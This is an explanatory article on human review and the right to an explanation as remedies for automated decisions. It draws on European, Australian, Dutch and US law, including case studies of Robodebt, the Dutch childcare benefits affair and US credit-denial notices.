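# Human review and the right to an explanation as remedies for automated decisions

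## Automated decisions and the two remedies

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or strongly shapes, such as refusing a loan, rejecting a job application or stopping a benefit. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), by the American digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, names landlords, employers, courts, insurers and police among the users of such systems. Some systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its rule from past cases, while others follow fixed rules written by programmers.

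Laws in Europe, the United States and elsewhere offer two main remedies to the affected person, meaning the person an automated decision is about. In a human review, someone with the power to change a particular decision reconsiders it. An explanation is an account of how the system works, or of why it produced a given result, and does not itself change the decision.

### How much the software decides

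The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the EU's data protection regulators, use online loan applications to show which decisions legally count as solely automated. A bank makes a solely automated decision if an algorithm decides the application and the website delivers the answer with no real human assessment beforehand, but not if a loan officer decides after software produces a credit profile. Software plays an even smaller role when it only supplies information, for instance by adding up an applicant's monthly outgoings for an officer who weighs them unaided.

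The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies its ordinary duties of fairness, accuracy and openness in all these situations. It adds special safeguards, including a right to human intervention, only for decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. The difference makes sense because a loan officer can hear the applicant out and has to answer for the result, while nobody has that role when software decides alone unless the law creates it.

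Much therefore depends on whether a person really took part in the decision. In British finance, 55% of AI applications involved automated decision-making in 2024, but only 2% of those ran fully autonomously, according to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO adds that many organisations class their systems as "decision support". That label can hide how much a system influences decisions. In 2017 police in Durham, England, began using a tool that graded suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the grade.

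The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, uses the Durham case as an example of automation bias in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The EDPS advises deployers (the organisations that use a system to make decisions) to presume that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on the software's recommendations. Lawyers use "meaningful human involvement" for the opposite case, in which the person has the authority, information and time to disagree.

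### The laws of 1978 and 1995

The boundary goes back to France's data protection law of 1978. Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing any ruling that judged a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and to contest the data and reasoning in automated processing whose results were used against them. Here and in later laws, to contest a decision means to challenge it and have the challenge considered and answered.

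The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 spread a similar rule across Europe. Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated evaluation of traits such as creditworthiness or performance at work. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by national law, provided there were safeguards for the person, such as a chance to put their point of view. Article 12 added a right to know the logic involved, so the directive contained early forms of both modern remedies.

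*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) describes how the European Commission expected this to work for loans when it presented a draft in 1992. A bank could approve applicants on a score alone, but after a negative score it should protect the applicant, for example by delaying its answer until staff had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. Bygrave was sceptical of the final article and compared it to a house of cards, because the right disappeared if any one of its conditions was not met. The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018, and its Article 22 is the direct successor to Article 15.

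### How a wrong decision stays wrong

Any system makes mistakes, and so do loan officers. What the remedies are for is the mistake that nobody corrects.

People affected by a decision often do not know that software played a part in it. Profiling creates new data about people that they did not supply themselves, and the Article 29 Working Party says this process is often invisible to them. Someone who does know that software was involved may still be unable to find an error in the decision. A loan applicant has seen the details she typed in but probably not the records the lender looked up, which may belong to another person with the same name.

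Finding an error helps only if someone with the power to correct it acts. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override the result, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. Willingness to help may not be enough either. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for Austria's social affairs ministry, says that employees who face such claims often do not know how to deal with them.

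Correction can also come too late. If police arrest and search a man because a system picked him out, an officer who later reviews the case may release him but cannot undo the arrest or the search.

### What each remedy gives

Human oversight is the general duty to have people supervise an automated system before, during or after its decisions. For example, a bank's staff might check a sample of refusals before they go out, without applicants having to do anything. Human review examines one decision, usually at the request of the person affected. Oversight can prevent harm if the check happens before a decision takes effect, while review lets applicants supply facts about their own lives that a supervisor could not know.

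Human review and explanation depend on much the same conditions to work. EDPS takes four from Sterz and colleagues: the person must be able to override the system, have enough information to judge its output, be free to disagree with it, and have intentions that fit the job. Meeting these conditions costs money. In a checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026) recommends formal and fail-safe arrangements for high-risk uses and accepts lighter ones elsewhere.

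Explanations can also be general or specific. A general explanation describes the system's purpose, inputs and logic for everyone, such as "we estimate the chance of repayment from income, debts and payment history". A specific explanation gives the reasons for one result, such as "we refused you because our records show a court judgment against you". A bank can publish a general explanation before anyone applies, but only a specific one lets an applicant check the reasons against the facts of her own case. A specific explanation may be counterfactual, meaning that it states what would have had to be different about the person for the result to change, such as €4,000 less debt.

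| | Explanation | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| What the person gets | Information | A new look at the decision, and possibly a new result |
| When it applies | Before a decision if general, after it if specific | After the decision; in Europe, chiefly where software alone decided |
| Who acts first | The deployer where the law requires a notice, otherwise the affected person | Usually the affected person |
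| Main cost to the deployer | Understanding and documenting the system | Trained staff and time for each case |
| What it can repair | Nothing directly, though it can expose a fault | Errors in one case, if the reviewer learns of them |

Bygrave pointed out that an organisation which must disclose the logic of its decisions has to understand that logic and keep it documented. Detailed disclosure may also expose trade secrets. Human review takes few resources until people start asking for it, and then someone has to deal with each request.

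Researchers disagree about whether a review needs an explanation to work. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under the GDPR, treats an explanation as a likely prerequisite for contesting a decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell were more doubtful in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They argued that if a person sets the software's result aside and decides afresh, an explanation of the old reasoning may be informative but will not affect the new decision. They also noted that the GDPR does not explicitly link explanation to contesting a decision. Each view holds in some cases, depending on what went wrong.

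### One refused loan, three faults

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant called Ana. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) give a simple model of lending decisions in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. The software uses the recorded facts about an applicant, *x*, to estimate *p(x)*, the probability that she will repay. The bank approves the loan if *p(x)* is greater than a threshold, *τ*. Say *τ* is 0.80 and Ana's estimate is 0.71 (the figures are invented). If the refusal is wrong, the fault could lie in *x*, in the rule, or in something that *x* leaves out.

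**Wrong data.** Ana's file contains a court judgment against someone else with the same name. From a general explanation, she would learn that the bank considers court judgments, which she might have guessed. A specific explanation would identify the judgment, and she would know at once that it was not hers. But she would still need the bank to correct the file and run the decision again before she could get the loan.

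Review alone may do no better, because a reviewer who doesn't check the court record will find the same judgment in the file and confirm the refusal. With both remedies, Ana can name the entry and bring proof that it is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues add that the correction must also change the result. By the bank's own standard, the refusal falls if *p(x)* rises to 0.86 without the judgment, but stands if it rises only to 0.76. They suggest letting applicants test a limited number of alternative inputs on the model, so that Ana could find out whether the correction would change her result.

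**A bad rule, correctly applied.** Now the file is accurate, but the software marks Ana down because many people in her neighbourhood have defaulted. A specific explanation exposes this rule, and Hospes and colleagues note that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. But the explanation does not settle whether the rule is lawful. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) makes this point about explanation methods generally, which describe how a system reached a decision but not whether it complied with the relevant rules.

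Review alone achieves very little here, because a reviewer who applies the bank's criteria faithfully will refuse Ana again. On Bygrave's reading, even a successful objection under the 1995 directive obliged the organisation only to re-examine its criteria critically, not to change them. With both remedies, Ana can at least challenge the rule itself, and a sympathetic reviewer might make an exception for her, but her neighbours would still face the same rule. Removing it would take action by a regulator or a court, or a change of policy at the bank.

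Many models are also too complex for anyone to trace directly how they reach a decision, so engineers use a second program to approximate the process afterwards. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, considers such approximations too unreliable a basis for overturning unfair decisions. Suppose the approximation shows that Ana would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. That looks absurd and may well reveal a flaw. But Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict with common sense, even when common sense is right, shows only that the model is wrong somewhere among cases similar to Ana's, not that it was wrong about Ana.

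**Circumstances the system does not record.** In the last version, the file is accurate and the rule is reasonable. Ana's income dropped last year because she was ill. She has since recovered and signed a permanent contract, but the software has no field for either fact. An accurate explanation would cite her irregular income, and a counterfactual one would state that twelve steady months would change the result. Ana would then know why the bank refused her, but she could only wait.

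This is where human review is strongest. A person can read the contract, and Ana may think of sending it even if nobody has explained the refusal. The argument for letting her send it is that a decision should rest on all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a version of this for ideal models, showing that taking more facts into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. An explanation still helps, because Ana then knows to write about her income rather than, say, her rent. But the bank has no model that includes her illness, so she has to persuade the reviewer that the new facts lift her above the threshold, and they end up negotiating.

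The scepticism of Wachter and colleagues fits fairly well when the automated decision missed relevant circumstances, because a new human decision can correct that without any explanation of the old one. It fits badly when the decision rested on a wrong judgment, since neither Ana nor the reviewer may ever notice the error without a specific explanation.

### Reasons for the remedies, and the main doubt

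One reason supporters give is accuracy, and two of the three loan cases bear it out. *The explanation dialogues* follows the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, who say that a right to contest corrects errors, prevents unjust outcomes and makes decisions more consistent.

Dignity is an older reason, and it applies even when the software is right. In 1990 the European Commission defended the forerunner of Article 15 as protecting people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It feared that institutions would otherwise judge a person by a "data shadow", the image left in their files. Bygrave thought that being judged by a machine might sometimes be a significant harm in itself. The ICO also cites a survey in which 91% of British adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

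The argument from accountability is that people inside an organisation cannot so easily blame the machine for a decision they must explain or reconsider. The Commission warned in 1992 that a computer's result looks objective, so officials might give it too much weight and abandon their own responsibility.

The main doubt about both remedies is that they leave most of the work to the individual. Ana has to discover that software was involved, ask for reasons, understand them, collect evidence and argue her case, probably while she still needs the money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts Edwards and Veale's 2017 observation that even an accurate explanation is not meaningful if the person cannot use it to contest, correct or object. A right that people must invoke also does not protect those who stay silent. The 1995 directive let countries choose whether protection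 depended on the person objecting. Belgium prohibited the decisions the directive covered, subject to exceptions, while Norway allowed them unless the person exercised a right to object.

Britain has recently moved closer to Norway's approach. Its amended law lets organisations make solely automated decisions more freely if they provide safeguards. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the regulator describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

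Lawmakers can shift some of the burden back to organisations. Under Article 36 of the French law of 1978, when someone disputed an entry in a file, the organisation holding it generally had to prove the entry was correct, unless that person had supplied the information or agreed to its disclosure. That would have helped Ana with the false court judgment but not with the neighbourhood rule. This gap is why the Electronic Frontier Foundation also wants deployers to assess their systems for bias and other harms, whether or not anyone complains.

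## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran between 2015 and 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Software compared tax records with the earnings people had reported, and the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people based on a faulty calculation. Around the same time, the Dutch tax authorities used a scoring program to select childcare benefit claims for inspection, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Australia had removed the human check that came before a decision. Dutch officials still checked the selected files, but they did not know why the program had picked them.

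### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's payment depended on them. The tax office had only a total for the year. Robodebt's software divided that total by 26 and compared the fortnightly average with the earnings the person had reported to Centrelink, the government's benefits office. Wherever the average was higher, the software recalculated the payment. The difference between the original and recalculated payments became a debt, which the recipient had to disprove.

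Suppose Jo earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits. She correctly reports no earnings for that period. The software averages her $13,000 income over the whole year and treats her as having $500 of unreported earnings in every fortnight on benefits. Assume the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 (an invented rule). Earnings of $500 would have entitled her to only $425, so the government claims back $175 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $2,275, although she owes nothing.

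Other people with the same tax record could actually owe money. All three people in this table earned $13,000 in the year, spent the same 13 fortnights on benefits and reported no earnings for those fortnights.

| | Real earnings per fortnight on benefits | Real overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo, who worked only in the other half of the year | $0 | $0 | $2,275 |
| Someone who earned the same amount all year | $500 | $2,275 | $2,275 |
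| Someone who worked only while on benefits | $1,000 | $5,525 | $2,275 |

Averaging gives the right answer only for the steady earner. It produces a false debt for Jo and misses more than half of what the third person owes. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who had written an expert report for the public inquiry into the scheme, explained in The Conversation that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. It suited students especially badly because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide.

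The tax office's figure for Jo is accurate, so her case resembles the version of Ana's loan application in which the bank correctly applied a bad rule. A reviewer who divides $13,000 by 26 again will confirm the debt. But Robodebt's rule was simple enough that Jo would have seen what was wrong if the letter had included one sentence saying that the government had spread her annual income evenly over the year.

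### What the letters left out

The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) notes that the Robodebt letters did not explain the basis of the debt, so recipients could not assess whether it was wrong or unlawful and had great difficulty challenging it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that in some periods the letters did not even include a phone number. Recipients had to check the information from the tax office and submit payslips and bank statements online. Jo would have found that the tax office had her income right, but this would not have helped her find the error.

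By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 of these notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. To handle inquiries, the department hired short-term staff who lacked the necessary expertise. Many people could not resolve their problem by phone or at a Centrelink office, and Centrelink refused to review debts unless the person produced payslips or bank statements. Those documents could be many years old, because the government had abolished a six-year limit on recovering such debts. Unlike France's law of 1978, Robodebt put the burden of proof on the individual, who had the fewest records.

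A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes held 303 hours of hearings and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The trade publication Mortgage Business reported that the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted Holmes's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

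CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the Commission's finding that "removing the human element" at the outset was a key factor in the harm. Debts based on incorrect or misapplied data went out with no review. This describes some versions of the scheme better than others. The scheme began in early 2015 with a pilot that Services Australia, the agency responsible, lists as a "Manual Intervention Process". An online system followed, and the news site BTW Media notes that later versions involved staff more. Averaging could produce a false debt in any version, so human review would have helped only if the reviewer had been free to reject the average.

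### Why tribunal rulings did not end the scheme

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was outside the benefits agency and could replace its decisions. The tribunal's first tier rejected the use of averaging in numerous cases, yet, as Community Legal Centres Australia points out, the scheme remained in place until 2019. Human review worked for recipients who appealed and won, but other recipients kept receiving letters based on the method the tribunal had rejected.

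The recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) indicate why the rulings had so little effect. The Commission wanted the agency to set up a system for identifying tribunal cases that raised significant legal issues and bringing them to senior officials. If such cases don't reach senior officials, the agency can lose one after another and carry on as before. The Commission also wanted the agency's lawyers trained to pay due regard to tribunal decisions, and asked the tribunal's successor to publish important first-tier rulings on social security. When rulings aren't published, a recipient in Perth has no easy way to learn that someone in Sydney has already won on the same point.

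The Commission also recommended that staff generally not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it. Otherwise, people may have to pay before the dispute is resolved, which many people on benefits cannot afford.

Other safeguards failed for reasons that had little to do with software. The Department of Social Services had received legal advice in 2014 that the plan needed a change in the law. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, looked into the scheme. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the department, concealed advice that the scheme was unlawful. Information Age, a technology magazine, reports that Wilson also told the Ombudsman that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The Ombudsman could have acted for everyone at once, including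 people who never appealed, but only with truthful information from the department.

### Compensation and accountability

Victims brought class actions from 2019 onwards. A first settlement of $112 million in 2021 did not account for the Royal Commission's later findings, and lawyers successfully challenged it. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $548.5 million, the largest class action settlement in Australian history, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 registered claimants are to share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, well above the total of the unlawful debts. In September the government planned to exempt the payments by law from tax and from the income tests for benefits,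 according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026 the NACC found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and another official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled staff of the Department of Social Services who were preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015. The NACC cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who in its view had been entitled to rely on departmental advice. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because it did not think the admissible evidence could prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

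### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch government covers part of the cost of registered childcare for working and studying parents, up to 96% for low-income households. It pays in advance and settles the exact amount later, so a family can end up owing a large sum. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authorities, who run the scheme, began using a "risk classification model" in 2013 to find claims that might be wrong or fraudulent.

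The developers built the model by comparing past applications that proved correct with those that proved incorrect. It awarded points for several dozen weighted risk factors and added them up to a risk score. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to an official for manual review. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. The government told Amnesty that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejected the argument because having or lacking Dutch citizenship still affected a person's score.

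The official who opened the file received no information about why the model had given it a high score, according to Amnesty, which cites an investigation the Dutch Data Protection Authority published in 2020. The model also included a self-learning algorithm, which could change how it worked without a programmer specifying the change.

The authorities could suspend a family's payments on selection alone, before an official had reached any conclusion. The official could then label the parent a fraudster, however small the error. A missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's own share, was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything the family had received and stop future payments. The bills easily reached tens of thousands of euros. If a parent with the fraud label had to repay more than €3,000, the authorities also recorded "deliberate intent or gross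 negligence" without checking, and the parent could not pay in instalments.

The authorities asked parents for more evidence but often would not say what was missing or wrong. Some families lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage, and others went bankrupt or broke up. Poorer households often had to repay more because they had been entitled to larger benefits. A parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented in December 2020, and the Cabinet resigned a month later. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and carers had come forward and 19,000 had received compensation. Amnesty objected that the fixed sum took no account of individual circumstances and offered no effective redress for discrimination.

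### A human check without the reasons

Jo's debt could go out without anyone looking at it. A Dutch file did reach a person, who had the power to decide but not all the information needed for meaningful human involvement. Knowing only that the model considers a file risky, an official can search it for faults but cannot tell whether the suspicion was reasonable in the first place. Almost any file may contain a late payment or an unsigned page. If the official had seen that points for citizenship had pushed a family over the line, there would have been a reason to doubt the selection. (How far officials follow a machine's advice in general is a matter for experiments.)

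In the Dutch affair, the authorities needed to explain both why they had selected a family for inspection and why the family had to repay. An official could have explained the repayment by pointing to a missing signature, without knowing why the family had been selected. That explanation would have let a parent find the signed contract and send it in, but it would not have revealed that the authorities were inspecting people without Dutch citizenship more readily than Dutch citizens who made the same mistakes.

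Better-informed officials would have solved only part of the problem, though. Amnesty attributes only some of the harm to the model. The repayment rules were themselves harsh, and the authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible. Some officials also shared the model's bias. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Human review offers little protection against discrimination when the reviewers use the same criterion as the model.

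Legal protections that apply only when no human is involved are poorly suited to the childcare benefits affair, because officials took part in many of the harmful decisions. Amnesty blamed the secrecy partly on the limited scope of the disclosure duties in data protection law. It asked the Dutch government to tell people about the logic and consequences of such decisions regardless of how much a human was involved. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a Dutch commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

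### Australia's disclosure duty from December 2026

Australia's new privacy rule does cover decisions in which a person has the final say. It takes effect on 10 December 2026 as Australian Privacy Principle 1.7, and applies to government agencies, organisations with an annual turnover above $3 million and some others. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), sets out three conditions in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026):

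- The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to affect someone's rights or interests significantly, for better or worse.
- The program uses personal information about that individual.

If all three apply, the organisation's privacy policy must list the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone, and the kinds to which it contributes in this direct way. *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, by HopgoodGanim Lawyers, points out that the rule covers ordinary software as well as AI. Robodebt's division by 26 would qualify, and so would a score that leads an official to inspect a claim, provided the link to the decision was close enough.

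Yet a policy that met these requirements would have done little for Jo. It could have disclosed that the agency used tax records and reported earnings to decide whether people owed money without mentioning averaging, because the rule requires organisations to disclose the kinds of information and decisions involved but not the method. Such a disclosure is less than a full general explanation, and much less than a specific one. Jo would also have had to find the privacy policy herself. The OAIC acknowledges that organisations do not have to notify the people affected, and that the duty creates no right to contest a decision or to request information.

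Western Australia has gone further. Since July 2026, bodies covered by its privacy law have had to tell people when they use automated systems for significant decisions about them. They must also explain on request how they use the system, and let people ask for human intervention.

An advantage of the national duty is that the regulator, the OAIC, can enforce it without waiting for a complaint. Mark Neely (2026) notes in *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* that a policy without the required content can lead to penalties of up to $66,000 even if nobody was harmed. In September the OAIC published *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) to help organisations comply. On 3 December it issued its first infringement and compliance notices under its new powers.

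Voluntary disclosure had been patchy, even in government. In October 2025 the OAIC examined the websites of 23 agencies that the law authorises to use automated decision-making. Only four (17%) disclosed in their published information that they used it. The regulator could not tell whether 74% of the agencies used it at all.

### The promised framework for government decisions

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services, with a clear path to review for the people affected. Under this framework, departments would explain on their websites, in plain language, how the process works, and would make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The Commission separately recommended considering a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. Expert scrutiny might have caught the averaging rule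 before the first letter was sent. But the website explanations would describe the process in general, so even all these measures together would not guarantee Jo the reasons for her own debt.

According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted all 56 recommendations fully or in principle, but promised only to consider action on these two. The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. In April 2026, an opinion article in The New Daily complained that nothing had changed on either the framework or the audit body. The OAIC said in May 2026 that the department's work was still under way. The NACC stated more favourably that the government had implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations for improving relevant processes, but it was referring to measures to prevent corrupt conduct.

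In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney thinks the reforms as a whole protect individual rights better than before but do little about the deeper structural causes. He thinks they may also help against systemic harm, though that is untested.

For now, neither the privacy rule nor the unfinished framework gives Australians a new national right to human review or to an explanation of their own case. They can still challenge government decisions under general administrative law, through a tribunal, the courts or the Ombudsman, much as they could during Robodebt. But a challenge may not lead to a human decision. The New Daily reports that for some newer automated assessments of vulnerable people, a reviewer in the department or at the tribunal can only order another assessment, which the system again decides. Under such a rule, the tribunal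 members who rejected averaging could only have sent Jo's case back for another automated decision.

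## Reasons for refused credit in the United States

An American lender that refuses someone a loan must give its main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, which is more than Jo or many of the Dutch parents received. Congress added this requirement in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* calls a landmark anti-discrimination law. But ECOA does not entitle the applicant to have anyone reconsider the refusal, so American lending shows how much an explanation can achieve without human review.

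### The two notices

Regulation B sets out the binding rules under ECOA. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal agency for consumer finance, writes the regulation and an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision once it has all the information it normally considers. A notice of refusal is usually called an adverse action notice. Lenders must also send one when they close an existing credit account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit.

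The letter must give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. It also can't cite an incomplete application if it had enough information to decide. Regulation B doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

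These requirements apply whether software or a loan officer makes the decision. If an applicant fails an automated score, the reasons must come from the score. If the score is borderline and an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. The lender must therefore still give reasons when a person is involved, whereas human involvement can take a decision outside the GDPR's special safeguards for automated decisions.

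The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which governs the companies that compile credit histories, requires a second notice. A lender that refuses a loan partly because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant then has 60 days to ask that agency for a free copy of her file. According to the Federal Reserve, a lender that used a credit score must also disclose the score, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered it. The law limits the list to four factors, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about the applicant.

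Key factors explain a score but not necessarily a refusal, since the lender may have looked at the score and then turned the applicant down because of her income. The CFPB therefore does not accept them as a substitute for the ECOA reasons. A lender that refuses someone over unpaid debts must cite those debts, not just the credit report that listed them. The reporting agency cannot supply the reasons either. Official sample letters, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 202—Sample Notification Forms*, state that the agency played no part in the decision.

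The FCRA covers more kinds of decision than ECOA but requires less. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* says that the FCRA also covers decisions about jobs and insurance. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a legal advocacy group for low-income consumers, adds rental housing and bank accounts, and points out that the FCRA does not require landlords or banks to give reasons. The FCRA also applies only if the information came from a reporting agency. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) says that when a lender refuses a borrower credit after checking her rental history, her rights depend on how the lender obtained that history.

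### Picking reasons from a scorecard

Many of these rules were designed with scorecards in mind. A scorecard gives the applicant points for each of several factors, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. Suppose Ana applies to an American lender whose pass mark is 200, and scores 165. (All the figures are invented.)

Under the commentary, the lender can find the principal reasons by comparing Ana's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. The lender may also use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either comparison.

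| Factor | Maximum | Ana | Average, just passed | Ana's shortfall | Average, all applicants | Ana's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 110 | 70 | 74 | 4 | 88 | 18 |
| Debts relative to income | 80 | 30 | 56 | 26 | 60 | 30 |
| Time in current job | 50 | 20 | 34 | 14 | 30 | 10 |
| Age of oldest account | 60 | 45 | 38 | −7 | 40 | −5 |
| Total | 300 | 165 | 202 | 37 | 218 | 53 |

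If the lender gives two reasons, both methods produce "debts relative to income", but the second reason is "time in current job" under the first method and "payment history" under the second. The results differ because people who only just pass also tend to have weak payment histories, so Ana's does not stand out among them. If the lender gave three reasons, both methods would produce the same three in a different order.

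Ana gets little more than the names of the factors. The CFPB does not require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against her, so they can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Lenders must disclose a factor even when its connection to creditworthiness is unclear, as in the commentary's example of the age of an applicant's car.

This is a specific explanation but not a counterfactual one. Ana needs 35 more points. Reducing her debts could earn her up to 50, so that alone might be enough, but staying in her job could earn her at most 30. She can't work this out from the letter, because it leaves out the points and the pass mark.

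### When factors interact

On a scorecard, high debts cost Ana the same number of points whatever her other answers are. A machine-learning model can treat a combination of factors as far worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose that a lender's model puts little weight on high debts or a new job separately, but a great deal on the two together:

| | Long in the job | New to the job |
|---|---|---|
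| Low debts | 230 | 220 |
| High debts | 220 | 165 |

Ana has high debts and a new job, so she scores 165, which is 65 points below an applicant with neither problem. How much of that loss is attributed to her debts depends on which factor is added first. Starting from 230, adding the debts first lowers the score by 10 points, and the new job then lowers it by 55. If the job is added first, it accounts for 10 points and the debts for 55. A program can average the two orders and assign 32.5 points to each factor, but this split is a convention, and the model contains no such figure. With ten factors, there would be more than 3.6 million possible orders.

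The commentary's two methods are hard to apply to this model because they start from the applicant's points on each factor, and this model doesn't award any. Even a letter that correctly named both factors would leave out the fact that Ana would pass with 220 if she fixed either problem. A list of two reasons suggests that she has to fix both.

In *Did artificial intelligence deny you credit?* (2017), the computer scientist Anupam Datta pointed out that lenders could explain refusals more easily when people made the decisions. Datta saw explanations becoming harder to obtain as AI assisted or replaced loan officers. The legal question was whether that difficulty excused lenders from explaining a refusal.

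### The Bureau's circulars and their withdrawal

In May 2022, the CFPB stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. Lenders could not defend themselves by arguing that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". In a footnote, the agency added that lenders relying on approximate explanations must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models.

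A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with lenders that choose reasons from the checklist in the official sample forms, and with models that use data people would not expect to affect a loan. EMARKETER's *CFPB says AI is not an excuse for vague or unclear explanations* gives the example of a lender that restricts someone's credit line because of where she shops. "Purchasing history" would be too vague a reason, and the lender would have to identify the purchases or shops that counted against her.

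The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, among 67 guidance documents. Acting director Russell Vought wrote in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the agency would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. The agency was also cutting back enforcement, and it did not consider anyone's reliance on the old guidance a reason to keep it. Vought said the agency might reissue some documents after a review, but the National Consumer Law Center still listed both circulars as rescinded in August 2026.

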